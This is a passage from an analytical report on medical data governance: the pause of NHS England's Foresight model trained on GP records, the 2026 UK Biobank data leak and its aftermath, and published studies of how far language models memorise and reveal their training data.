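| Advisory Group for Data, or its predecessor | Discussed several times between 2020 and February 2024 | First discussion cited is from 15 May 2025, after the press release |
| NHS England's data uses register | Listed | No separate entry |

NHS England defended the process by telling Digital Health News that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The minutes support that statement, but the last discussion they record took place about two years before Foresight began in 2023. The GPs' representatives had reviewed a contract for research on heart disease and COVID-19, and nobody appears to have consulted them again when the consortium decided to train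 a generative model under it.

Some of medConfidential's other arguments are weaker. In its complaint, the group infers from the register's ban on sub-licensing that there should have been no separate projects under the umbrella. But sub-licensing normally means passing data to another organisation, so the ban doesn't clearly stop existing members of a consortium from starting a new study.

Members of the public helped the board to approve and shape the research, and the centre published a summary on its website. Public contributors can say whether a project seems worthwhile and whether its explanation makes sense, but they can't stand in for the GPs who supplied the records. The web page is also poor notice to 57 million people, most of whom have never heard of the centre.

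### The objection and the pause

On 29 May 2025, the joint GP IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP emailed NHS England. It recommended pausing Foresight and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known about the training, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The RCGP was concerned that the data might have been used "beyond its scope" and warned that losing patients' trust would undermine any benefits from AI (RCGP, 2025).

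NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. medConfidential complained that NHS England was investigating itself and that the review's question was too narrow.

The campaigners report that NHS England also ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects, a decision recorded in the advisory group's minutes of 5 June. A week later the Advisory Group for Data reviewed the pending projects that the consortium's board had already approved and didn't support most of them.

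A later medConfidential article, *The Adolescent Health Study*, quotes the advice the group gave after HDR UK revised its applications. The group wanted NHS England to carefully review any future changes to eight of the projects. It also said that published outputs should come from COVID-19 purposes and that applications should be transparent about "any creation of data models".

These minutes are the best evidence that the internal board had been too lenient, because they show that independent reviewers disagreed with it about projects it had approved. Poor paperwork may have caused some of the problems, since revised applications did better. HDR UK didn't submit Foresight to the group, and medConfidential concedes that nobody knows what the group would have said about it.

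### Was the training data personal data?

*Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, NIHR UCLH BRC's publicity for Foresight, describes records from which personal information "has been stripped away". Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, called NHS data "anonymised". If the records were anonymised, data protection law wouldn't apply to the training, and patients would have no right under that law to object.

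medConfidential argues that the data was only pseudonymised. NHS England had replaced each person's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code, but every other field was unchanged. The complaint gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. The dates of her maternity care are almost certainly unique, so anyone who knows when the children were born could find her and then read the rest of her history. Foresight's data covers only about five years, and three separate births in that time would make her stand out even more.

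The ICO's guidance, which the complaint quotes, treats pseudonymised data as personal data. According to medConfidential, NHS England maintained that no personal data was involved because it used codes and contracts. That view has some merit for the researchers, who worked under supervision and had agreed to rules on handling the data. It is much harder to defend for NHS England itself, because the service it set up in 2026 to share GP records with medical studies relies on finding individual participants in the same data.

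medConfidential has the better of this argument, and it may have won it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asserts that the ICO, HDR UK and the Foresight team now all agree that the data is personal. That is the campaigners' description of their opponents' position, and they add that the investigation report doesn't seem to be public.

According to the 2025 complaint, the project never assessed how it would prove that the model's weights contain no personal data. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called privacy in generative health models an "open, unsolved scientific problem" and recommended keeping such models under strict NHS control.

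### What the secure environment prevented

Foresight has stayed inside the secure data environment, where only approved researchers could work with the data. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but, according to NHS England, had no access to the records, the model or its outputs. NHS staff had to check any results before they could leave the environment. Ellershaw and colleagues write that the agreement covering the data also restricts the model and its predictions, which is close to the American rule that treats such a model as a data derivative.

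Because of this, NHS England could stop the work by suspending access, without having to trace copies on university servers or persuade a company to withdraw a product. Even medConfidential, which accuses both organisations of breaking their own rules, reported in July 2025 that the model was in a locked folder and still under NHS England's active control.

The boundaries inside the environment may have been weaker. medConfidential alleges that any data available to HDR UK's centre was open to all of its projects. It points to a dataset on patients' ethnicity that the centre probably held but the Foresight team doesn't list among its sources. The group infers that nobody can be sure what the model was trained on. The omission is weak evidence that the team used the dataset, and NHS England could presumably check its own records. But restricting access by project matters for purpose limitation,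 because approving a project for one purpose does little to limit how data is used if every researcher in the environment can open every file.

The pause also came after training. Suspending access prevented further use, but it didn't undo the training on GP records that doctors had objected to. No one has announced that the team or NHS England has deleted the model.

### Results that nobody outside has checked

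In August 2026 the team published a preprint about the national model. According to the preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, before they lost access. They had also generated predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes and run a first evaluation. They hadn't yet asked to export the results, so the figures never went through an output check and are still in the environment. The preprint contains no results from the model, and there is no public evidence of how accurate Foresight's predictions are.

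This makes some of the earlier publicity look premature, including the case study's claim that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" for healthcare. medConfidential offers the team three options: produce checked results, admit that the claims had no basis, or admit to ignoring the rules on outputs. A more ordinary explanation is that the team was extrapolating from the hospital model, which clinicians had tested. That would justify some optimism about a national version but wouldn't show that it worked.

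The output check kept unreviewed results from leaving the environment, as it should, but once the project was paused, this also left other scientists unable to judge whether the benefits were large enough to justify using the data. A regulator weighing the project's public value would need someone to evaluate the model inside the environment.

The ICO's conclusions are also known only second-hand. According to medConfidential, HDR UK argued that NHS England made all the decisions about access. The ICO accepted this and found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for how the data is used. The complaint against HDR UK then ended. The same article says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, but found that HDR UK hadn't followed NHS England's rules. Those findings could be compatible, since a project can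 have a permitted aim and still skip a required review. Without the report, it isn't possible to tell how closely the ICO examined the COVID-19 purpose.

medConfidential believes the preprint contradicts HDR UK's defence. It tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK's centre first, and it credits one author with having "coordinated approvals". Neither detail settles who was legally responsible, because an organisation can handle applications on another's behalf. The board's power to approve or refuse projects is better evidence that HDR UK was making real decisions.

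medConfidential's 2026 article still describes Foresight as "paused", more than a year after a suspension that was meant to last for the length of a review. It also says that HDR UK has asked NHS England for permission to move its work to a secure environment in Wales.

### The GP data gets a second purpose

In February 2026 the health secretary directed NHS England to share the GP data for health research beyond COVID-19. As Gray explains, a study can receive a patient's GP record only if the patient has explicitly consented to sharing it with that study, or if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and the Mental Capacity Act allows the research.

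NHS England and the health department must approve each study. NHS England audits how the study team obtains consent, and the Advisory Group for Data reviews what participants agreed to. The study team then signs a data sharing agreement, which NHS England lists in its public register. The team can let other researchers use the records only through a secure data environment.

The first three applicants were UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, which all hold health data from large numbers of volunteers. This time, GPs' representatives were consulted before any records were shared. In 2025, a panel that included representatives of the BMA and the RCGP examined the consent checks and was satisfied with them.

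The direction took effect on 10 February, and the next day NHS England issued a notice requiring practices to provide the data for the new purpose. The practices didn't have to send anything, because NHS England already had the data. NHS England's *GP data for Consented Research Service* explains that the national opt-out doesn't apply, since each participant has specifically agreed to share their GP record. Participants who change their minds have to contact the study, which then arranges with NHS England to stop the sharing.

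medConfidential says that the direction "formally" tore up the promise to use the data only for COVID-19, after years of lobbying by UK Biobank and others. It is true that a minister removed a limit under which GPs had supplied the records. For patients who haven't joined an approved study, though, the COVID-19 limit still applies, and those who have joined one were asked first. The stronger objection concerns the next change. NHS England still holds GP records for most of the population, and a future health secretary could issue another direction with weaker conditions.

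Gray's paper doesn't mention AI, so it leaves open whether someone who agreed to "health research" has also agreed to the training of a generative model. The paper also offers no way to restart Foresight, because most of the 57 million people in the model's training data never consented to any of these studies. To use their GP records again, the Foresight team would need NHS England to accept the model as COVID-19 research, or the government to approve another new purpose.

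## Case report: UK Biobank data that left controlled access

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data, blood samples and body scans from about 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to let university and company researchers around the world use their data for health research in the public interest. Foresight never left NHS England's secure environment, but for 12 years UK Biobank sent researchers copies of its data to keep on their own computers. It can't suspend access to those copies. In April 2026, data on its participants appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

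The fullest account is an oversight committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June. The committee wasn't independent of the charity, because its chair also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee and its secretary is the general counsel. But many of the report's figures are embarrassing for UK Biobank, which makes them easier to believe.

### From downloads to a platform

Under the system UK Biobank introduced in 2012, a research team applied with a specific question. UK Biobank checked who the researchers were. Their institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, the charity's form of data use agreement, which normally ran for three years. The institution promised to keep the data secure, use it only for the approved project, share it with nobody else and delete it at the end. The team then downloaded a de-identified dataset chosen to fit its question.

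The fit between a project's purpose and the data it received loosened in 2016 and 2017, when UK Biobank had genetic data to offer. It began accepting projects that would search the data for hypotheses, and it gave them general datasets. Applications from abroad rose substantially. An exploratory purpose still limits the field of research but does little to limit the amount of data, because nobody knows in advance which variables the study won't need.

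UK Biobank began building its online Research Analysis Platform in 2020, largely because sending out petabytes of whole genome sequences was impractical. Wellcome, a foundation that funds medical research, contributed £20 million. Researchers could use the sequences only on the platform, but they could still download most other data.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for everything. By the end of August it had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing project workspaces. Researchers still needed to export their results for publication, so the platform let them download files they had created. Nobody checked the contents of those files. A researcher could copy participants' records into a new file, label it as results and download it. UK Biobank prohibited this and covered the rules in compulsory training, but had no technical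 means of stopping it.

UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, the framework that British secure data environments use, but it took "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications. That review might catch a published table that exposes someone, but it won't catch a spreadsheet that its owner never intends to publish.

The charity knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until output checks were in place, and it started procuring an automated checking system two months before the incident. The agreement protected the GP records, but hospital diagnoses and other health data were already on the platform without those checks.

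### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba where members of the public sell to each other. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or publicly available summary statistics, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

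One seller advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank approached the seller as a possible buyer, obtained screenshots and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login to export the data. At Tongji Hospital, the source of another listing, a temporary employee had accessed the data through a registered researcher's account.

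The remaining listing included a screenshot of coded identifiers that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital contacted the seller, reviewed the dataset and said it was not its own. UK Biobank's analysts then matched the dataset to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. At the time of the report, nobody had explained how a listing for one project's data came to include another project's identifiers. UK Biobank had banned the Beijing hospital and its collaborator from further access, and had written to the Shanghai hospital for an explanation.

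The coded identifiers work somewhat like a watermark, letting UK Biobank trace leaked records to a project by comparing them with what it gave each project. They don't show who took the data, so UK Biobank had to ask the hospitals, and it couldn't independently verify their answers.

UK Biobank vets every researcher, and each institution confirms once a year that everyone with access is properly registered. Neither check stops an unregistered person from using a registered colleague's login. The company running the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank's searches for exposed data missed all the listings. An outside risk expert hired by the committee concluded that, without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about them.

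UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but the evidence for this is limited. Xianyu sellers deliver data outside the site, through channels such as cloud storage. A UK Biobank contractor obtained five datasets connected to Xianyu listings, and one appeared to contain participants' records, so at least one seller was able to deliver.

### Files on GitHub

Most of the known exposures resulted from carelessness rather than crime. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish the code behind their results. Many researchers put it on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and some have uploaded participants' data along with it. Anyone who finds the files can copy them before UK Biobank notices.

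Luc Rocher, who studies privacy at the Oxford Internet Institute, tracks the legal notices in which UK Biobank asks GitHub to remove files. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, posted in April 2026 under the name Cynddl, Rocher reported 110 notices aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. These figures cover only the exposures that UK Biobank found and pursued through formal notices to GitHub. The committee mentions the same problem on several other sites, including Zenodo and Gitee. The count also doesn't measure how many participants were affected or how badly, because a repository might hold a few columns of data or a great many.

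### Whether anyone can recognise a participant

Earlier in 2026 the Guardian tested whether someone could find a particular participant, who had agreed to cooperate, in leaked UK Biobank data. Rocher summarises the result in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, saying that two pieces of information can be enough to identify a participant correctly.

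After the newspaper's article of 14 March, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote to participants that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years (*A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins, 2026). The committee also knew of no case in which someone had identified a participant without that person's active cooperation, and it expressed this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000.

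The Guardian's test shows that someone with the right two facts can identify a participant. It involved only one volunteer, so it can't show how often this would work, since some facts fit a single participant and others fit thousands. The volunteer also supplied information that a stranger would have had to find elsewhere, though a relative, colleague or former partner may already know it. UK Biobank's rate counts only the identifications the charity has heard about, which makes it less informative than the test. Someone who recognised a neighbour in a leaked file would have little reason to report it.

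Besides removing names, UK Biobank withholds free-text medical notes, rare occupations and the name of the hospital that admitted a participant. It blurs faces on brain scans. When researchers ask for location, it normally gives it to the nearest square kilometre, or to a 10-kilometre square in thinly populated areas. A participant's genetic sequence is still unique after other details are removed, but an attacker would need a second copy with a name attached to identify the participant.

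In a letter introducing the report, the committee's chair assured participants that researchers receive no indirectly identifiable information. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's own recommendation, in which it acknowledges "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" about the risk of identification. The committee asks UK Biobank to join other research resources in commissioning outside work on how easily someone could identify participants, taking account of rare diseases, what participants post on social media and the abilities of the latest AI models.

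The committee also wants a faster review of AI models trained on the records. It sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' data. That risk makes the missing output check more serious, because a researcher could treat a trained model as a project result and expect to export it from the platform.

### Where the downloaded copies are

The listings drew attention to a much larger amount of data that researchers had downloaded with UK Biobank's permission. The committee's figures are approximate, and they overlap because one project can involve several institutions.

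| Group | Size | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received downloads, 2012 to mid-2024 | More than 4,000 | Most had ended |
| Institutions allowed to download | 1,500 | Some contracts current, others expired |
| Institutions that hadn't confirmed deletion | 700 | Contracts expired, duty to delete still in force |
| Projects still running with downloaded data | 1,200 | Due to end and delete by April 2027 |
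| Institutions exempt from the 2024 restriction | 200 | Could typically keep data until the end of 2026 |

UK Biobank reminds project leads to delete the data when a project ends and to confirm that they have. If they don't, it asks a senior contact at the institution to make sure it happens. These steps achieved little, as 700 confirmations are outstanding. But 700 institutions don't necessarily still have the data, because a project lead may have deleted everything and ignored the form, or moved to another university before the reminder arrived.

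A completed form isn't strong evidence either, because UK Biobank, like NIH, relies on the researcher's word. *Confirming data destruction in AMS*, a UK Biobank guide for researchers, describes how the project lead or lead collaborator goes through a list of places where data may have been stored, including laptops, email, cloud storage and backups. For each one, they state whether it held data and choose a deletion method from a menu. They then declare that every copy is gone. The guide covers snapshots of virtual machines and old versions of documents, but doesn't mention models trained on the data.

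The committee recommended that UK Biobank remove as many downloaded copies as possible, obtain confirmation of deletion and audit the results, starting with the riskiest cases. UK Biobank had already begun contacting institutions. The science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords on 28 April that the charity was going back to all of them to confirm deletion (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026).

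In August UK Biobank announced that it would hire the accountancy firm KPMG and the standards body BSI to do some of this work. According to UK Biobank's *Data deletion Inspections* (2026), the two firms will gather evidence from about 1,000 institutions and report whether those institutions have deleted the data. UK Biobank awarded the contracts without competition, citing "extreme and unavoidable urgency". The transfer agreement already gave UK Biobank the right to audit deletion, but the committee doesn't describe any use of that right before the incident.

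As of early December 2026, neither firm's findings appear to be public, so UK Biobank has been asking researchers to delete data for more than a decade without any published estimate of how many did. Even a thorough audit will miss some copies. Rocher told the Science Media Centre that auditors can visit an institution that downloaded the data, but it is too late to retrieve files that have leaked online.

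### Output checks and a closed platform

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and terminated running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen the platform in early May.

The committee recommended that no participant's records should be able to leave the platform. UK Biobank's solution is an airlock, which holds each outgoing file until a person or software has checked it. Checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so the charity is buying an automated system. One part will hold the files, and the other, which UK Biobank calls a "decision engine", will use AI to judge which files are safe and which need human review. The report's summary gives early 2027 as the date for the automated system, but its detailed timetable puts completion of the decision engine between April and June.

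In the meantime, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that UK Biobank would reopen in phases from September, with researchers able to work on the platform but not download their results. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of files by hand. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

The closure has harmed researchers mainly by delaying their work. Louise Thomas, who works on medical imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre in June that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were stuck. She also objected to ending the exemptions from the platform rule. People who develop new ways of analysing scans need to work with the images directly, and she says their models can take months to build and run, which isn't feasible on the platform. Thomas acknowledges her interest. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist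 who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, argued that restrictions delay discoveries and that this harm is rarely visible. He is probably right, but neither he nor the committee quantified it.

Rocher thinks the recommendations don't go far enough and prefers systems such as OpenSAFELY, to which researchers send their code instead of working directly with the records. That would make it much harder to copy participants' data into a file and label it as results. It is less clear whether such a system would suit work like Thomas's, in which researchers need to look at the images.

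The September date also slipped. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* said the platform would reopen only after outside experts confirmed it was secure and the public bodies that supply health records gave their approval. In mid-September researchers were still asking on UK Biobank's website when they would regain access. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that Collins had announced the security firm's approval on 22 October but was still waiting for the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening". That suggests access has begun to return or soon will, but UK Biobank doesn't appear to have confirmed that anyone is back on the platform.

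### What the contract could enforce

UK Biobank's strongest sanction is to refuse further access. It banned the Second Xiangya Hospital and required the project's lead to delete all the data, including copies downloaded in earlier years. The lead confirmed the deletion, but UK Biobank again had to take this largely on trust.

UK Biobank is now using the same leverage on everyone else. Researchers can return to the platform only if their institution has completed its training and annual reports and confirmed that it has deleted the data from every project that has ended. This will probably produce many of the missing confirmations, because universities want the data, but only the inspections give them much reason to check that the confirmations are true. An institution that no longer wants UK Biobank's data loses nothing by ignoring the access conditions and the inspections, unless the charity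 is prepared to sue it, possibly in a foreign court.

The contract is even less useful against people who never signed it. UK Biobank has no transfer agreement with GitHub, so its removal notices rely on American copyright law, which was not designed to protect medical records. Rocher noticed that the notices often target particular files instead of a whole repository, possibly to support the copyright claim. Alibaba had no obligation under the agreement either. UK Biobank had written to the company's address for removal requests by 17 April, and it asked the British government for help on 20 April. By the next morning, the listings it had sent to the minister seemed to be gone. The Information Commissioner's Office is considering whether a third party committed a criminal offence, but it may struggle to act against someone in China.

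Participants can withdraw at any time. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they wanted to, and most of them chose to end all further use of their data. UK Biobank can remove their records from the platform and tell approved projects to stop using them, but it can't stop the use of copies whose holders it doesn't know. The main criticism in medConfidential's *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context* is that UK Biobank no longer knows who has the data.

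An AI developer that shares a training dataset under contract would face the same difficulty. It could threaten to withhold the next version from a customer who refused to delete the last one, but the threat wouldn't work on a customer who needed no more data, or on anyone who had obtained a copy from that customer.

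## Experiments on what trained models keep of their data

Even if every institution deleted its downloaded UK Biobank files, any models that researchers had trained on those files would still exist, with their weights unchanged. NIH avoids this problem by making researchers destroy the model as well as the data. Whether other developers would need to go that far depends on how much of the data their models keep.

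How much a model keeps of its training data varies greatly, even between items in the same dataset. One large model can reproduce a famous novel almost word for word but very little of most other books it was trained on. In tests, models trained on coded hospital records have revealed little about individual patients, while a model trained on doctors' notes has revealed a great deal.

### How researchers test for memorisation

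In *prompted extraction*, the tester gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues with the original words. If the passage is long and unusual enough, the model is very unlikely to have produced it by chance.

In *membership inference*, the tester tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, but they also assign a high probability to any ordinary sentence. To tell training text from ordinary text, the most careful testers train "reference" models, some with the record and some without it, and check which group the tested model resembles.

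*Planted canaries* are random strings that researchers add to the data before training. If a researcher writes a random six-digit number into a patient's file, nothing else in the data can help a model guess it. A model that later favours that number over other six-digit numbers must have memorised it.

Researchers often score membership tests by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen one that was not in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

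| Test | What success shows about one person | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted extraction | The weights hold that passage about her, if it is too distinctive to guess | A longer prompt or access to the weights might bring it out |
| Membership inference | Her record was probably in the training data, which is sensitive if everyone in the data had the same disease | The model might still reproduce parts of her record |
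| Planted canaries | Nothing directly, but the same training could have memorised her details too | Her real details may be easier to memorise than the canary, for instance because they appear more often |

An early study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that the share of training text a model reproduces rises with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the data and the length of the prompt. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in a given factor raised the share by a similar amount. Larger models also reproduced more in other model families, but the effect of duplication was less regular there.

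These findings gave developers a privacy reason to remove duplicates, but doing so helps less than it seems to because near-copies also add to memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that such copies are common in real datasets even after deduplication. The effect came mainly from shared wording, not shared meaning. If ten websites quote a blog post with small changes, a developer could remove every exact duplicate and still train on the passage many times.

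### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed extraction study of individual works, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They picked half the books at random. The rest included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

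The team moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires high accuracy on most tokens, since even a model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

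On average, the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, with 70 billion weights, had memorised about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. About 91% of *Harry Potter* lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts, and 43% in passages it would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta, the figure was under 0.4% even at the one-in-a-hundred threshold. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

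The positive results are convincing because Cooper and colleagues also ran the test where it should find little memorized text. A Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the Bible. When tested on books published after their training, the Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations.

The negative results are less reliable, because a developer who runs only the standard test, with 50-token prompts, can miss most of the text a model has memorized. With prompts of that length, the team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the Llama model. With 800-token prompts, they could extract nearly 80%.

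A low average extraction rate gives little reassurance to someone whose writing is in the training data. The woman with the stroke blog would need a test of her own posts. They are probably less likely to be memorised than a famous novelist's books, because fewer sites copy them, but the study covered only books. Memorisation also depends heavily on training choices. The same Llama model had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Chinese models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%.

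Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully prevent people from extracting its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted book text from some commercial models, though not in every case.

### Finding out whether a record was used

Membership inference works much less well on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text to find out how well the strongest tests could do. The models had 10 million to 1 billion weights. When the team trained models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

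Repetition made the records easier to detect. In one experiment, the team trained one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so that both did the same amount of training. The detection AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Developers commonly repeat the text they rate most highly, as the Olmo 3 team did, so their highest-rated sources may be the most exposed.

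Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a record was in a model's training data and how easily they could extract that record from the model. A developer therefore can't offer a membership test's failure to detect someone's data as evidence that its model won't reproduce it.

The weak results also limit what outsiders can enforce. A blogger who suspects that a company ignored her deletion request can't reliably confirm it by testing the finished model. The best tests require training many comparable models, which only a large developer could afford. Records of what went into the training pipeline would be much better evidence.

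### Models trained on coded health records

Memorisation is harder to identify in health records than in novels, because a model can often predict a patient's details from general medical knowledge. If it predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes, it has probably learned some medicine, not memorised the patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a 36-year-old who has tuberculosis. A good model should suggest the disease if the prompt mentions weight loss and a cough, but the same answer to a prompt that mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain suggests that the model has memorised a particular patient.

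The team tested EHRMamba2, a model that learns from sequences of medical codes, using de-identified hospital records from the MIMIC-IV research dataset. They prompted it with part of a training patient's record, removed any codes that directly revealed a sensitive condition, and measured how well its output predicted that condition.

| Sensitive condition | AUC from basic details such as age | AUC from the first 50 codes |
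|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 |

An outsider who knows only a patient's age therefore learns almost nothing. The higher scores in the last column are harder to interpret, because a competent doctor who had never met the patient could also make better predictions with 50 codes from their history. To demonstrate memorisation, the researchers would need to find that the model predicts less accurately for similar patients outside the training data.

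They tried to separate the two explanations by changing the patient's age in the prompt. If the model stops predicting the condition after a small change, they argue, it was probably recalling an individual. One prompt described a 48-year-old who went to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, which the team flagged for further checks. But age affects the real risk of many diseases, so a shift in the prediction doesn't prove memorisation. They also ran a membership test on 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data and found no statistically significant difference.

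In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation by planting canaries in the training data. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record for 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, then trained a small model, with 49.5 million weights, on those records. Because the labels were random, medical knowledge could not help the model predict them.

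The AUC for recovering the labels of training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 when the model performed best. For patients outside the training data it stayed at 0.5, the level of chance. The model had therefore memorised something about its patients as a group, but anyone using it to infer one patient's label would be wrong nearly as often as right. The researchers also trained a model far too long on only 1,000 patients, and their test recovered those patients' labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

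In another test, Stibbe and colleagues prompted the original model, which had no canaries, with just enough of a record to match only one training patient. Depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had it and in 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data. They note that this doesn't rule out memorisation, because a depression diagnosis may come later in the record than the text they generated.

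*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) also reached a reassuring conclusion, after membership attacks on four types of model. But the methods behind such conclusions vary a lot. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) compares the membership tests that developers of artificial health records have used. One test always labels the half of the records closest to the artificial data as training records, regardless of what the data looks like. An attacker who wanted to be sure about a handful of unusual patients would use a much stricter rule, so a poor score on that test is weak evidence about the risk to those patients.

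These results don't settle the question for Foresight, so someone would have to run the tests on it directly. Foresight is about five times the size of Stibbe and colleagues' model, which gives it more room for individual details, but it was trained on data from roughly 250 times as many patients, which leaves less room for each one.

### A model trained on doctors' notes

The most worrying health result comes from free text. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes that still contained names, covering 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They then tested how much someone could learn about a patient by giving the model facts they could plausibly already have.

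When the researchers supplied only public details such as age, occupation and marital status, 4.8% of the average generated note matched the patient's real notes word for word. When they supplied the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9% of the outputs contained at least one copied passage. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, so the details of one appointment could bring out text from several others. When the researchers also supplied the opening sections of the latest note, the copied share of the average generated note reached 85.6%.

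They then checked whether the output revealed six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis they compared four groups of about 100 patients: those with and without the diagnosis, inside and outside the training data. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. With public details, the output was no more revealing for patients in the training data than for those outside it. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.223 higher for training patients than for outside patients, and the AUC for training patients reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The comparison with matched outside patients makes this much stronger evidence of memorisation than a high AUC alone.

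People close to the patient are best placed to misuse such a model. A relative who has seen an appointment reminder could have all the details the researchers used. Health systems usually restrict access by profession or research purpose, but neither restriction would stop a relative who was allowed to query the model for another reason.

These figures may not be typical, for several reasons. The AUCs count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, on average about a third of outputs for abortion and HIV. Nearly half the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of the training patients, so false alarms would make up a larger share of positive results in a real clinic. The team deliberately trained on patients with sensitive diagnoses, used identifiable notes and went through them three times. About 36% of the copied tokens came from standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings,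 that reveal little about anyone.

The contrast with the coded records is still large, but the studies differ in too many ways to say that free text alone explains it. Qwen is nearly 200 times as large as Stibbe and colleagues' model, and doctors often paste old notes into new ones, a repetition that encourages memorisation.

Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that up to 87% of the content memorised during an earlier stage of medical training remained after fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower tasks. Some of that content, such as accurate clinical guidelines, is useful, so developers wouldn't want to remove all of it.

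### Removing data from a finished model

The most dependable way to remove a record's influence is to delete the record from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. That is practical for a small model like Foresight, but for a leading commercial model it would mean repeating one of the most expensive computing jobs in the world, even if the request covered only one blog post. Developers could collect deletion requests and retrain once a year, but the old model would remain in use until then.

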